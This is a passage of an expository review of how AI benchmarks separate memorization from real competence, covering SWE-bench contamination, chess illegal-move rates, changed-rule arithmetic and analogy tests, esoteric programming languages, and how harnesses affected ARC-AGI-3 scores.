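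The sixth model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 29.2% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. It never reproduced a hidden option or word exactly but had the highest rate of partial matches, 76.6%. Reddy and Karmakar propose that it stored the content of MMLU without the wording. A fault in the evaluation software seems more likely. If the software scored R1's long reasoning instead of its final answer, that reasoning would share many words with the hidden option but never match it exactly.

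### Whether memorized text breaks more suddenly

Djiré and colleagues tested eight open code-writing models for memorization, using 19 benchmarks. They assume that performance on memorized text collapses after a small change, while performance on understood text declines gradually. To illustrate this, they had GPT-4o complete a Shakespeare poem and a recent BBC article as more and more of the text was corrupted. Its completion of the poem broke down abruptly. But a poem differs from a news article in many ways besides being in the training data, and one pair of texts can't show which difference caused the breakdown.

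For each benchmark problem, the team made five increasingly altered versions, either by paraphrasing the instructions or by renaming more of the variables in the code. They collected three answers to each version and averaged the results. If $P_j$ is the average performance at level $j$, with the original at level 0, the sensitivity is the largest fall from one level to the next:

$$S = \max_j (P_j - P_{j+1})$$

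A model whose successive scores are 0.95, 0.94, 0.30, 0.29, 0.28 and 0.27 has a sensitivity of 0.64. A model whose score declines steadily from 0.90 to 0.30 has a sensitivity of 0.12, although the two models' final scores are similar.

StarCoder, an open model whose developers disclosed some of its training data, provides a rough test of the premise. The disclosed data included two collections of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest. StarCoder's sensitivity was about 0.8 on APPS, as the premise predicts, but it was far lower on the other code-writing benchmarks, including CodeContest. At best, then, high sensitivity reveals some of the material a model trained on.

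Low sensitivity is just as ambiguous. Researchers have long suspected that CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws and their repairs, was in models' training data, yet every model's sensitivity on it was below 0.1. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned general patterns of security flaws, but they acknowledge that a model may also learn to tolerate noise around text it has seen many times. A model would also have zero sensitivity if it failed every version of a problem or gave the same answer whatever the code.

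High sensitivity can come from a gap in knowledge, as Djiré and colleagues note, or from luck. Suppose a model passes half of its attempts regardless of the wording. With three pass-or-fail attempts at each of six levels, the largest fall in its pass rate will average about 0.5 by chance. The study used finer measures of performance and settings that made answers less random, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. To test the premise properly, researchers need to control a model's training data, so that they can retrain it without an example and see what changes.

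### Coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 public Python projects. Each task gives a model the description of a real bug and the code from before the fix. The model's solution must pass hidden tests, most of which the project's own programmers wrote. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 as a checked subset of an older benchmark, and AI companies widely reported their scores on it.

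In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task, varying its prompts over 15 turns. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one task when given only the task's ID.

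This is strong evidence that the tasks, or the code they came from, were in the training data, but it doesn't show how much that raised the scores. A model that can recite a fix when pressed may not have needed it to solve the task, and OpenAI does not say what share of the tasks the models could recite. Knowing a project well also has practical value, since a programmer who has worked on it for years will fix its bugs faster. But this knowledge covers only 12 projects, and it may not help with a company's private code.

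Contamination matters more when a task has faulty tests. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features it didn't request. These faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to get much above 84%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description didn't state, and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

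OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where the same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI later audited the benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249.

Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so at least 56 must have been on broken tasks. Tests that accept incomplete solutions could explain about 30 of these. For the rest, the model must have met requirements that were missing from the instructions or contradicted them, by luck, by good guesses about the project's conventions, or by remembering the original code. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for benchmarks that experienced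 programmers write specifically to test models.

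## Familiar subjects with unfamiliar cases or changed rules

The rules of chess apply to every position, including ones that have never come up in a game. A system that has learned the rules should follow them as reliably in a strange position as in a well-known opening, while one that relies on memorized patterns should break them more often as positions become less familiar. Evaluators can test for this difference by keeping a domain's rules and using less familiar cases, or by changing one of the rules.

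### Illegal moves on unfamiliar boards

Pleiss and colleagues tested language models on 1,500 chess positions, split evenly among common openings, positions reached by random legal moves, and boards with randomly placed pieces. For the boards with randomly placed pieces, a program put both kings and up to ten more pieces per side on random squares and discarded impossible positions. Each model received a position as a line of text and had to name the best move and justify it in at most three sentences, without using tools.

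Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any person, scored the moves in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The loss from a move is

$$\text{loss} = \min(1000,\ \max(0,\ E_{\text{before}} - E_{\text{after}}))$$

where $E$ is Stockfish's evaluation of the position for the player who moves. Turning an advantage of half a pawn into a disadvantage of two and a half pawns costs 300 centipawns, about the value of a knight. An illegal move counts as 1,000, the same as a move that loses to checkmate.

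The study's two baselines are random legal moves and Lc0, an engine that learned chess by playing against itself. Given two seconds per position, Lc0 had an average loss between 4 and 54 centipawns in all three groups, so even the random boards have good moves that a fast player can find.

The table shows how often the models proposed illegal moves. Gemini and Claude ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and the two older GPT models have no such setting.

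| Model | Common openings | After random moves | Random pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Every model gave its move in two notations. The GPT figures here come from one and the Gemini and Claude figures from the other, so small differences between the companies' models mean little.

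Illegal moves are stronger evidence against rule mastery than weak moves. Finding a good move may be harder on a strange board, and people would probably play worse there too, just as chess masters remember less of a random position. But a player can check whether a move is legal without judging how good it is, by going through the rules one at a time, and the rules are the same on every board. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which experts and novices had to detect checks on boards that showed the pieces as unfamiliar letters. Both groups took longer than with the usual symbols, but their error rates stayed below 1%.

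Even so, legal moves may be harder to find on the random boards. A player whose king is under attack (in check) must deal with the attack at once, so most moves are illegal. The player to move was in check on 54% of the random boards but in only 0.4% of the common openings. Random boards with a check accounted for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on all random boards, depending on the model.

Check accounts for almost all of the illegal moves that GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made on the random boards. Its illegal-move rate was 21.9% on random boards with a check and 0.9% on those without. If checks had been as rare on the random boards as in the openings, its overall rate there would have been about 1% instead of 12%. Responding to check is one of the rules, so GPT-5 still hasn't fully mastered them, but the gap is narrow. Models that answered almost immediately had a broader problem. On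 boards without a check, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate rose from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% with random pieces.

Claude's 72.0% rate of illegal moves on random boards also depends on the test setup. Anthropic's interface requires a limit on answer length, which Pleiss and colleagues set at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). On 200 of the 500 boards, Claude reached the limit because it wrote out its reasoning, against the instructions. An answer cut off before it gave a legal move counted as illegal. Among the other 300 answers, 54.3% were illegal, still far above the 2.2% in common openings.

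Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that no people played the same positions and that unfamiliar positions may be harder, so they treat the decline in move quality as weaker evidence. They also define good play in familiar positions as memorization, but someone who understands chess would play the openings well too. The evidence that the models rely on stored patterns is therefore the decline between groups of positions, and most of that evidence comes from models that had little chance to reason.

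### Two ways to measure the same gap

More reasoning made GPT-5 play much better in every group, but it is harder to tell whether it also made GPT-5 less dependent on familiar positions. The table gives GPT-5's average loss in centipawns, including the penalty for illegal moves.

| GPT-5 setting | Common openings | Random pieces | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal reasoning | 52 | 846 | 16 | 795 |
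| Moderate reasoning | 12 | 299 | 25 | 287 |

Pleiss and colleagues measure the gap as the ratio of the loss on random boards to the loss in openings, and conclude that reasoning widened it. The ratio rose because reasoning removed 77% of the loss in openings but only 65% of the loss on random boards. The difference between the two losses, however, shrank by almost two-thirds, because the loss on random boards was far larger to begin with.

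A ratio can be misleading when its denominator is small. If reasoning had cut the loss on random boards to 299 but left the loss in openings at 52, the ratio would have fallen to about 6. That would suggest better generalization, although this model would play worse than the real one. The difference is also an imperfect measure because it can only get so large. No move can lose more than 1,000 centipawns, and with minimal reasoning GPT-5 was already close to that maximum on random boards.

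The penalty for illegal moves also affects the result. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 3% of the openings. At 1,000 centipawns each, these added 30 centipawns to its average loss, more than all its legal mistakes together. In a separate analysis, Pleiss and colleagues also give the loss from legal moves alone. With minimal reasoning, it was 26 in openings and 537 on random boards. With moderate reasoning, it was 9 and 186. The loss on random boards was about 20 times the loss in openings at both levels. The boards that remain after leaving out illegal moves may be easier, but the analysis shows that the ratio's rise from 16 to 25 depends on how the study scored illegal moves.

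The same problem affects the study's claim that reasoning becomes less efficient on unfamiliar boards. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens per opening and 17,000 per random board. Its loss fell by 22.5% per 1,000 tokens in openings and by 3.8% on random boards. In absolute terms, however, its loss fell more on random boards, by about 32 centipawns per 1,000 tokens compared with 12 in openings. The suggestion that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization therefore depends on measuring the improvement as a percentage.

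Someone deciding whether to trust a model in strange positions should look first at its loss there. A loss of 299 is about a knight per move, enough to decide most games between strong players. The result was even worse with minimal reasoning, as GPT-5's legal moves on random boards were no better than legal moves chosen at random.

Pleiss and colleagues also argue that progress between generations is slowing. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss fell by 70% in openings but by only 6% on random boards. But with moderate reasoning, GPT-5's loss on random boards was about two-thirds lower than GPT-4o's. The slowdown therefore applies to models that answer almost immediately, and developers have recently put much of their effort into models that reason first.

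Newer models still make illegal moves in full games. *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of a chess leaderboard that Claude wrote in July 2026, reports a score that multiplies the share of legal moves by the share of games with no illegal move. GPT-5.4 scored 0.915, GPT-5.5 scored 0.890 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.764. GPT-5.4 therefore finished at least 91.5% of its games without an illegal move. An AI-written summary is a weak source, but it mentions a useful experiment in which an unspecified version of Claude Opus received a list of the legal moves. Its share of legal moves rose from 8% to 73%, so working out which moves are legal seems to be much of the problem. More than a quarter of its moves were still illegal, so it must have another difficulty as well, perhaps with the answer format.

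Separate questions about the rules could show where such failures begin. In *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), 1,100 of the 3,500 questions test only the basics. Models must list the pieces on a board, determine whether a king is in check, find the legal moves, or update the position after as many as 15 moves. A model that tracks the position incorrectly will play illegal moves even if it applies the rules for each piece correctly.

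### Arithmetic in base nine

A changed-rule task goes further than an unfamiliar case because it makes the usual answer wrong. In base nine, for example, 27 + 46 is 74 instead of 73. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) altered 11 tasks this way and tested GPT-4 and three other models of the time.

They also checked whether the models understood each new rule. In base nine, they asked for the number after a given one, such as 30 after 28. A model that passes this check but fails at addition has not simply overlooked the instruction. The table shows GPT-4's results on five of the tasks when prompted to think step by step.

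| Task | Change | Usual version | Changed version | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base nine | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out a Python program's result | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises defy common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
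| Completing a set in a card game | One matching rule changes | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

Guessing gives 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 had almost no success with the swapped pieces, although it always knew where they started.

GPT-4's accuracy followed how common a base is more closely than how different it is from base ten. Without step-by-step instructions, it got 82.3% in base eight, 23.4% in base nine, 38.4% in base eleven and 63.0% in base sixteen. Programmers often use bases eight and sixteen, so these bases probably appeared much more often in its training data. It did better in base sixteen than in base nine or eleven even though base sixteen has six extra digits to learn. Base nine's slightly longer sums are unlikely to explain such a large drop from base ten, because sums in base eight are longer still on average.

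However, the results do not show that GPT-4 had only memorized its sums. After 16 worked examples, its accuracy in base nine rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, and stored answers to ordinary sums would not have been enough for that. Depending on the prompt, the same model could therefore look like the imaginary System A, which has stored patterns, or System B, which has the rules. The examples may have taught GPT-4 the method or helped it use a method it already had.

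Wu and colleagues see another sign of memorization in longer sums. When the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base ten and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base nine. But a general method with a fixed chance of error at each digit would also produce the fall in base nine, since doubling the digits would square its accuracy and $0.386^2 \approx 0.149$. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist. Models that did better on the usual tasks also tended to do better on the changed ones.

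*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found similar trouble in two small models trained with reinforcement learning. When the premises of a problem contradicted known facts, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model. In their written reasoning, the models went back to those facts instead of using the new premise.

### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

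If a b c d changes to a b c e, most people say that i j k l should change to i j k m. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 outperformed the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these letter-string puzzles. The psychologists argued that language models had developed a general ability to reason by analogy.

Ordinary alphabetical order appears throughout training data, so *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) tested people and models on the same kinds of puzzle with invented alphabets. Some alphabets had between 2 and 20 letters out of place, and others used symbols instead of letters. Every puzzle showed the alphabet it used.

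On the simplest puzzles, people did about as well with the invented alphabets as with the ordinary one, while the models did much worse. Across all alphabets, people solved 75.4% of these puzzles, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. The models could usually name the letter before or after a given one, so they seemed to understand the new order. People solved only 35.8% of the puzzles with one added complication, such as a reversed sequence, so the simplest puzzles give the clearest comparison.

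In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the models were failing at counting rather than at analogy. One of their alphabets contains the sequences v g m and f z t. If q a h v changes to q a h m, the last letter has moved two places, so k w b f should change to k w b t. A solver who understands the analogy but miscounts the places will get the wrong answer.

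To test this, Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to look up each letter's position. It solved 70 of 120 puzzles, and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from people's. It got nine of the ten puzzles in one group wrong, and in those nine it had not used code to measure the distance between letters. Webb and colleagues also tried a new alphabet and got nearly the same results, so GPT-4 had not memorized the published puzzles.

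This is good evidence that trouble with counting caused some of the failures, but the experiment changed two things at once. GPT-4 had instructions to give only the answer when working without code, but could also write out its reasoning when working with code, which might have helped by itself. Giving the model a numbered alphabet, with and without written reasoning, would separate the two effects. Trouble with counting also doesn't explain failures well on puzzles in which a letter moves by just one place, because these need only the next letter in a list, which models could usually find when Lewis and Mitchell asked for it directly.

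Another of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments used puzzles that Webb and colleagues had invented, each a three-by-three grid of digits with one cell missing. The missing cell was always at the bottom right in the original puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell moved it in one version and replaced the digits with symbols in another.

| Solver | Original puzzles | Missing cell moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
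| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 did better than people on the original puzzles but much worse after the missing cell was moved. It could always say where the missing cell was, so trouble counting cells doesn't explain the drop well. A missing cell at the end may suit a program that learned to predict how a text continues, while one in the middle requires the program to use the cells that come after it. If so, GPT-4 could find the pattern but depended on the missing cell being at the end.

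Counting is less of an obstacle for newer models. In a letter-counting test, *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found that six models were right 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with high reasoning. Two Claude models made no mistakes either way. Finding positions in a shuffled alphabet is a slightly different task, but counting would be an unlikely reason for a current model to fail the puzzles with reasoning turned on.

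### Unusual programming languages

Some working programming languages are strange on purpose. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any effect. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) used five such languages to test whether models can apply their programming skills under unfamiliar rules.

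The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. No model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any of the unusual languages, even with the documentation in the prompt. Adding three solved examples raised scores by less than one point on average. Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores to a lack of training data. But these languages are also hard by design, and the study has no scores from people. An experienced programmer might also do badly when writing Brainfuck with at most five attempts.

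Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reported a very different result on the same problems. Its harness let models keep files and run programs any number of times. The table compares GPT-5.4's best score from the first study with its score in the new harness.

| Language | Prompts and up to five attempts | Full harness |
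|---|---|---|
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% |

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest models often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited this, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Claude Opus 4.6. JavaScript and Rust worked about as well as Python for GPT-5.4, so it didn't depend on Python in particular. It still solved far more problems directly than in the first study, so the chance to test and correct programs must have helped too.

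Like SF with his running times, the models relied on a familiar skill, but a Python program that produces working Brainfuck has to follow Brainfuck's rules exactly. Their success is therefore evidence that they had mastered those rules, at least when they could use tools. It also shows that the first study's low scores were a poor measure of what GPT-5.4 could do.

Weaker models did not benefit from advice alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems both before and after reading a description of the Python method. With a small library of ready-made Python parts, it solved 64. Sonnet could use the method but could not build the parts itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7 with the same library.

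The six models that Sharma and colleagues tested scored between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, but their averages on the four unusual languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. Models with similar scores on familiar material differed widely in how well they adapted. The languages are public, though, so some models may have had more practice with them than others.

### Controls for a fair test

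A drop on altered material is hard to interpret unless people take the same test. In the grid puzzles, moving the missing cell lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 33.3 points and raised people's by 5.6, so GPT-4 lost about 39 points relative to people. Wu and colleagues made no such comparison. They expect that people could adapt to the new rules given enough time, which is plausible, but someone adding in base nine under time pressure would make mistakes too.

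A check on the new rule should cover every step the main task needs. Asking for the next number in base nine tests carrying but not adding, and asking for the next letter in a shuffled alphabet does not test counting two places. A model that passes one of these partial checks has understood part of the rule, but if it then fails the main task, the cause could be a step the check left out.

Evaluators need to know the domain to match the difficulty of familiar and unfamiliar cases. For chess, they could choose familiar and unfamiliar boards with the same share of checks and similar numbers of legal moves. For arithmetic, they could compare several new bases, as Wu and colleagues did, and see whether accuracy varies with difficulty or with familiarity.

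| Study | People took the altered test | Separate check on the rules | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleiss and colleagues | No | No | Many more checks on random boards |
| Wu and colleagues | No | Yes | Roughly matched in some tasks |
| Lewis and Mitchell, simplest letter puzzles | Yes | Yes | About equal for people |
| Webb and colleagues | Yes | No | Same puzzles for people and GPT-4 |
| Sharma and Chopra | No | No | Same problems, much harder languages |

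Lewis and Mitchell's design is the strongest of these, but they tested models from 2023 or earlier, which had to answer without written reasoning. Repeating their study with current models, with and without reasoning and tools, would be more informative than another test that lacks a human comparison.

Success on a well-controlled test of this kind would show that a model has mastered the new rule, but not that it has general competence. The instructions state the rule and the rest of the domain stays familiar, so a model can pass without being able to work out unknown rules for itself.

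## Games whose rules must be discovered

People can usually work out the controls and goal of an unfamiliar video game by trying things. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether AI systems can do this too. Its games have no instructions, so a system must discover the rules, not just apply them. Chollet began the ARC-AGI series in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, and the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation now runs it.

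### The grid puzzles that came first

ARC-AGI stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence. Each task in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of colored grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, for example by filling in every closed shape. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to another grid. Every task is meant to be unique, and the foundation keeps the tasks it uses for official scores private. People need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about five minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 task.

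Language models did badly on these puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024 (Chollet, quoted in Willison 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public tasks, but it was tested on 100 hidden ones (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024), so memorized answers are unlikely to explain its scores. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

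The foundation believes that practice on similar puzzles explains some of this progress. As one piece of evidence, it cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as numbers and did not mention ARC or say which color each number stood for. Gemini still called 3 green and 6 magenta in its written reasoning, which matches ARC's color code. It must have learned the code from ARC material in its training data, though this doesn't show how much that material raised its score.

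Competition entries are better evidence of how far practice can go. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry, which relied heavily on computer-generated puzzles, scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, later scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. GPT-3 was more than 2,000 times as large. A model that small can't store much knowledge about anything else, so a system can evidently get a fair score on these puzzles without general competence.

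### How the games work

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games, on March 25, 2026. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation uses another 55, which are semi-private, to test companies' models over the internet. It keeps the last 55 fully private for the competition.

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors, which language models receive as text. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help. The games avoid letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", and they require only a basic understanding of objects, shapes and physics. The first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned earlier.

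The foundation also tried to make every game different from the others and from existing video games. As a practical check, its designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

In a public game called cd82, for example, the screen shows a container and a small target picture at the top left. A player could solve it like this:

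1. Try the keys, and find that one turns the container and another dips it in paint.
2. Notice that the container's position affects where the paint goes.
3. Guess that the goal is to copy the picture in the corner.
4. Turn the container the right way before each dip until the result matches the picture.
5. Use the same ideas in the next level, where the task is harder.

The player has to act to get information, and only finds out whether it guessed the goal correctly when the level ends. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first step within six moves but never connected the two keys with the target picture, and scored 0% on the game.

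### Counting actions

A system that tries enough moves may win by luck. In a 2025 preview competition, the best entry used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, then explored as many of these as it could. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The foundation therefore scores systems by how many actions they need compared with people playing for the first time.

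Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it. The score for a completed level is

$$\left(\frac{\text{baseline actions}}{\text{actions the system took}}\right)^2$$

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on the level. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, but this can't make up for unfinished levels. Each level is weighted by its number, so the second counts twice as much as the first and the third three times as much. Thinking and running code don't count as actions unless they change the game.

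Very different performances can therefore produce similar scores. In a game with six levels, a system that finishes the first three as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or about 29%. A system that finishes all six but takes twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%. Someone who wants to know whether a model can learn the rules at all should look at the levels it completed as well as the score.

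ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The 100% means that people can complete every game and that anyone who matches the baseline on every level gets full marks, not that the average person scored 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A system that scores 50% on those games therefore does about as well as the average tester, not half as well.

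OpenAI also notes that nobody tells the models how the scoring works. The foundation's prompt gives winning as the goal and doesn't mention efficiency. A model that explores a level thoroughly before finishing it loses points for a choice that might be sensible elsewhere.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The table gives scores on the semi-private games. The standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. A provider adapter uses the features a company offers its customers for managing long tasks.

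| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

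Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest of the March scores, and the lowest was 0.1%. The foundation stops a system after five times the baseline number of actions, so any level the system finishes earns at least 4%. An average below 1% therefore means that the models failed nearly every level, not just that they were slow.

The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from Faisal's report of the December 4 competition results. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with an adapter. Fable's 97.7% is from the foundation's list of results, which has one score per model and doesn't specify the harness. It is presumably an adapter score, because Fable scored 81.2% with the standard harness.

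News coverage often compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the comparison that spread in September was between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

### What OpenAI's two settings changed

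GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. When the company looked at the model's attempts, it found two causes in the harness.

OpenAI's models reason privately before they act. The standard harness deleted this reasoning after every move, so Sol had its past moves and some short notes but not the plans behind them. It had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 screens. The sixth level of one public game takes about 50 actions, so the harness could drop the start of the level before the player finished it.

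OpenAI turned on two settings that it also uses in its own products. One keeps earlier reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. No frontier model had passed the first level of one game with the official harness, but Sol finished all six levels with the new settings.

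Nobody trained Sol between these two tests, so neither new skills nor extra practice can explain the difference. The 13.3% partly measured how well the model plays without access to its earlier reasoning. OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion, but the foundation's tests of GPT-6 Astra support it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it stayed between 98.4% and 99.9% across the same range.

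According to TNW, Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning was set to "none". If that setting really turns private reasoning off, the adapter had none to keep, so most of the benefit must have come from a better record of the game. More effort probably helped so much with the standard harness because the model had to work out again on every move what it had already figured out.

In 2025, researchers also disputed whether a test's format had caused the failures. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, researchers at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. The models had to write out every move, and their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. The researchers took this as evidence of a limit on the models' reasoning. In a reply, Alex Lawsen pointed out that 15 disks need 32,767 moves, more than the models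 could fit into an answer, and that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Models could write a short program that produced the moves for 15 disks. However, format does not explain all the failures. Some models already failed with about ten disks, even though ten disks need only 1,023 moves, which would have fitted into an answer. Giving the models the method did not help. Those models seem to have been weak at following a long procedure without mistakes, even though they knew the procedure.

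### The case for a standard harness

The foundation has good reasons to give every model the same plain interface. It wants to measure how a system deals with something nobody prepared it for, but people who design a harness for these games can build their own understanding of the games into it. To show this, the foundation published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Giving every model the same prompt and no tools also makes it easier to compare models from different companies.

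The foundation compares its official test to a person who walks into a testing center with no knowledge of the games, but that person remembers what they were thinking one move ago. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted general settings that are open to all customers and weren't developed for this benchmark, but rejected harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. The foundation now reports both standard and adapter scores, which seems the best solution. The adapter score better estimates what people can get from the product, while the standard score shows how models compare under the same restrictions.

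A specially built harness can lead testers to the opposite mistake of crediting a model with an ability it lacks. Researchers at Duke University built one that let a model search its own history of the game by writing Python code. On a version of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both ways. Someone who tested only TR87 might have concluded that Opus 4.6 could learn new games almost as well as people.

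The results suggest that success on one game predicts little about the next. The foundation goes a little too far in taking them as evidence that such harnesses work on the games their builders have seen and fail on others. The researchers had worked with three public games, and neither TR87 nor BP35 was one of them, so the harness helped with at least one new game.

Some of the highest scores with special harnesses are hard to interpret. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against the game so far, and use it to plan. They reached 99% with two Claude models, but on the public games, which any harness designer can study. They also ran a second model on every game where the first scored below 80, and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system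 AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

General tools may transfer better than game-specific advice. Tufa Labs won the first 2026 milestone prize with a small open model that played by writing Python. ARC Prize reports that the team found hand-made tools made the model worse, and that the third-placed entry scored best with all its extra components switched off. In December, Tufa Labs won the overall ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%.

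### Mistaking new games for old ones

Because a score doesn't show why a system failed, the foundation examined 160 recorded games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose official scores were 0.43% and 0.18%. It used AI coding tools to compare the models' written reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and then people checked the findings.

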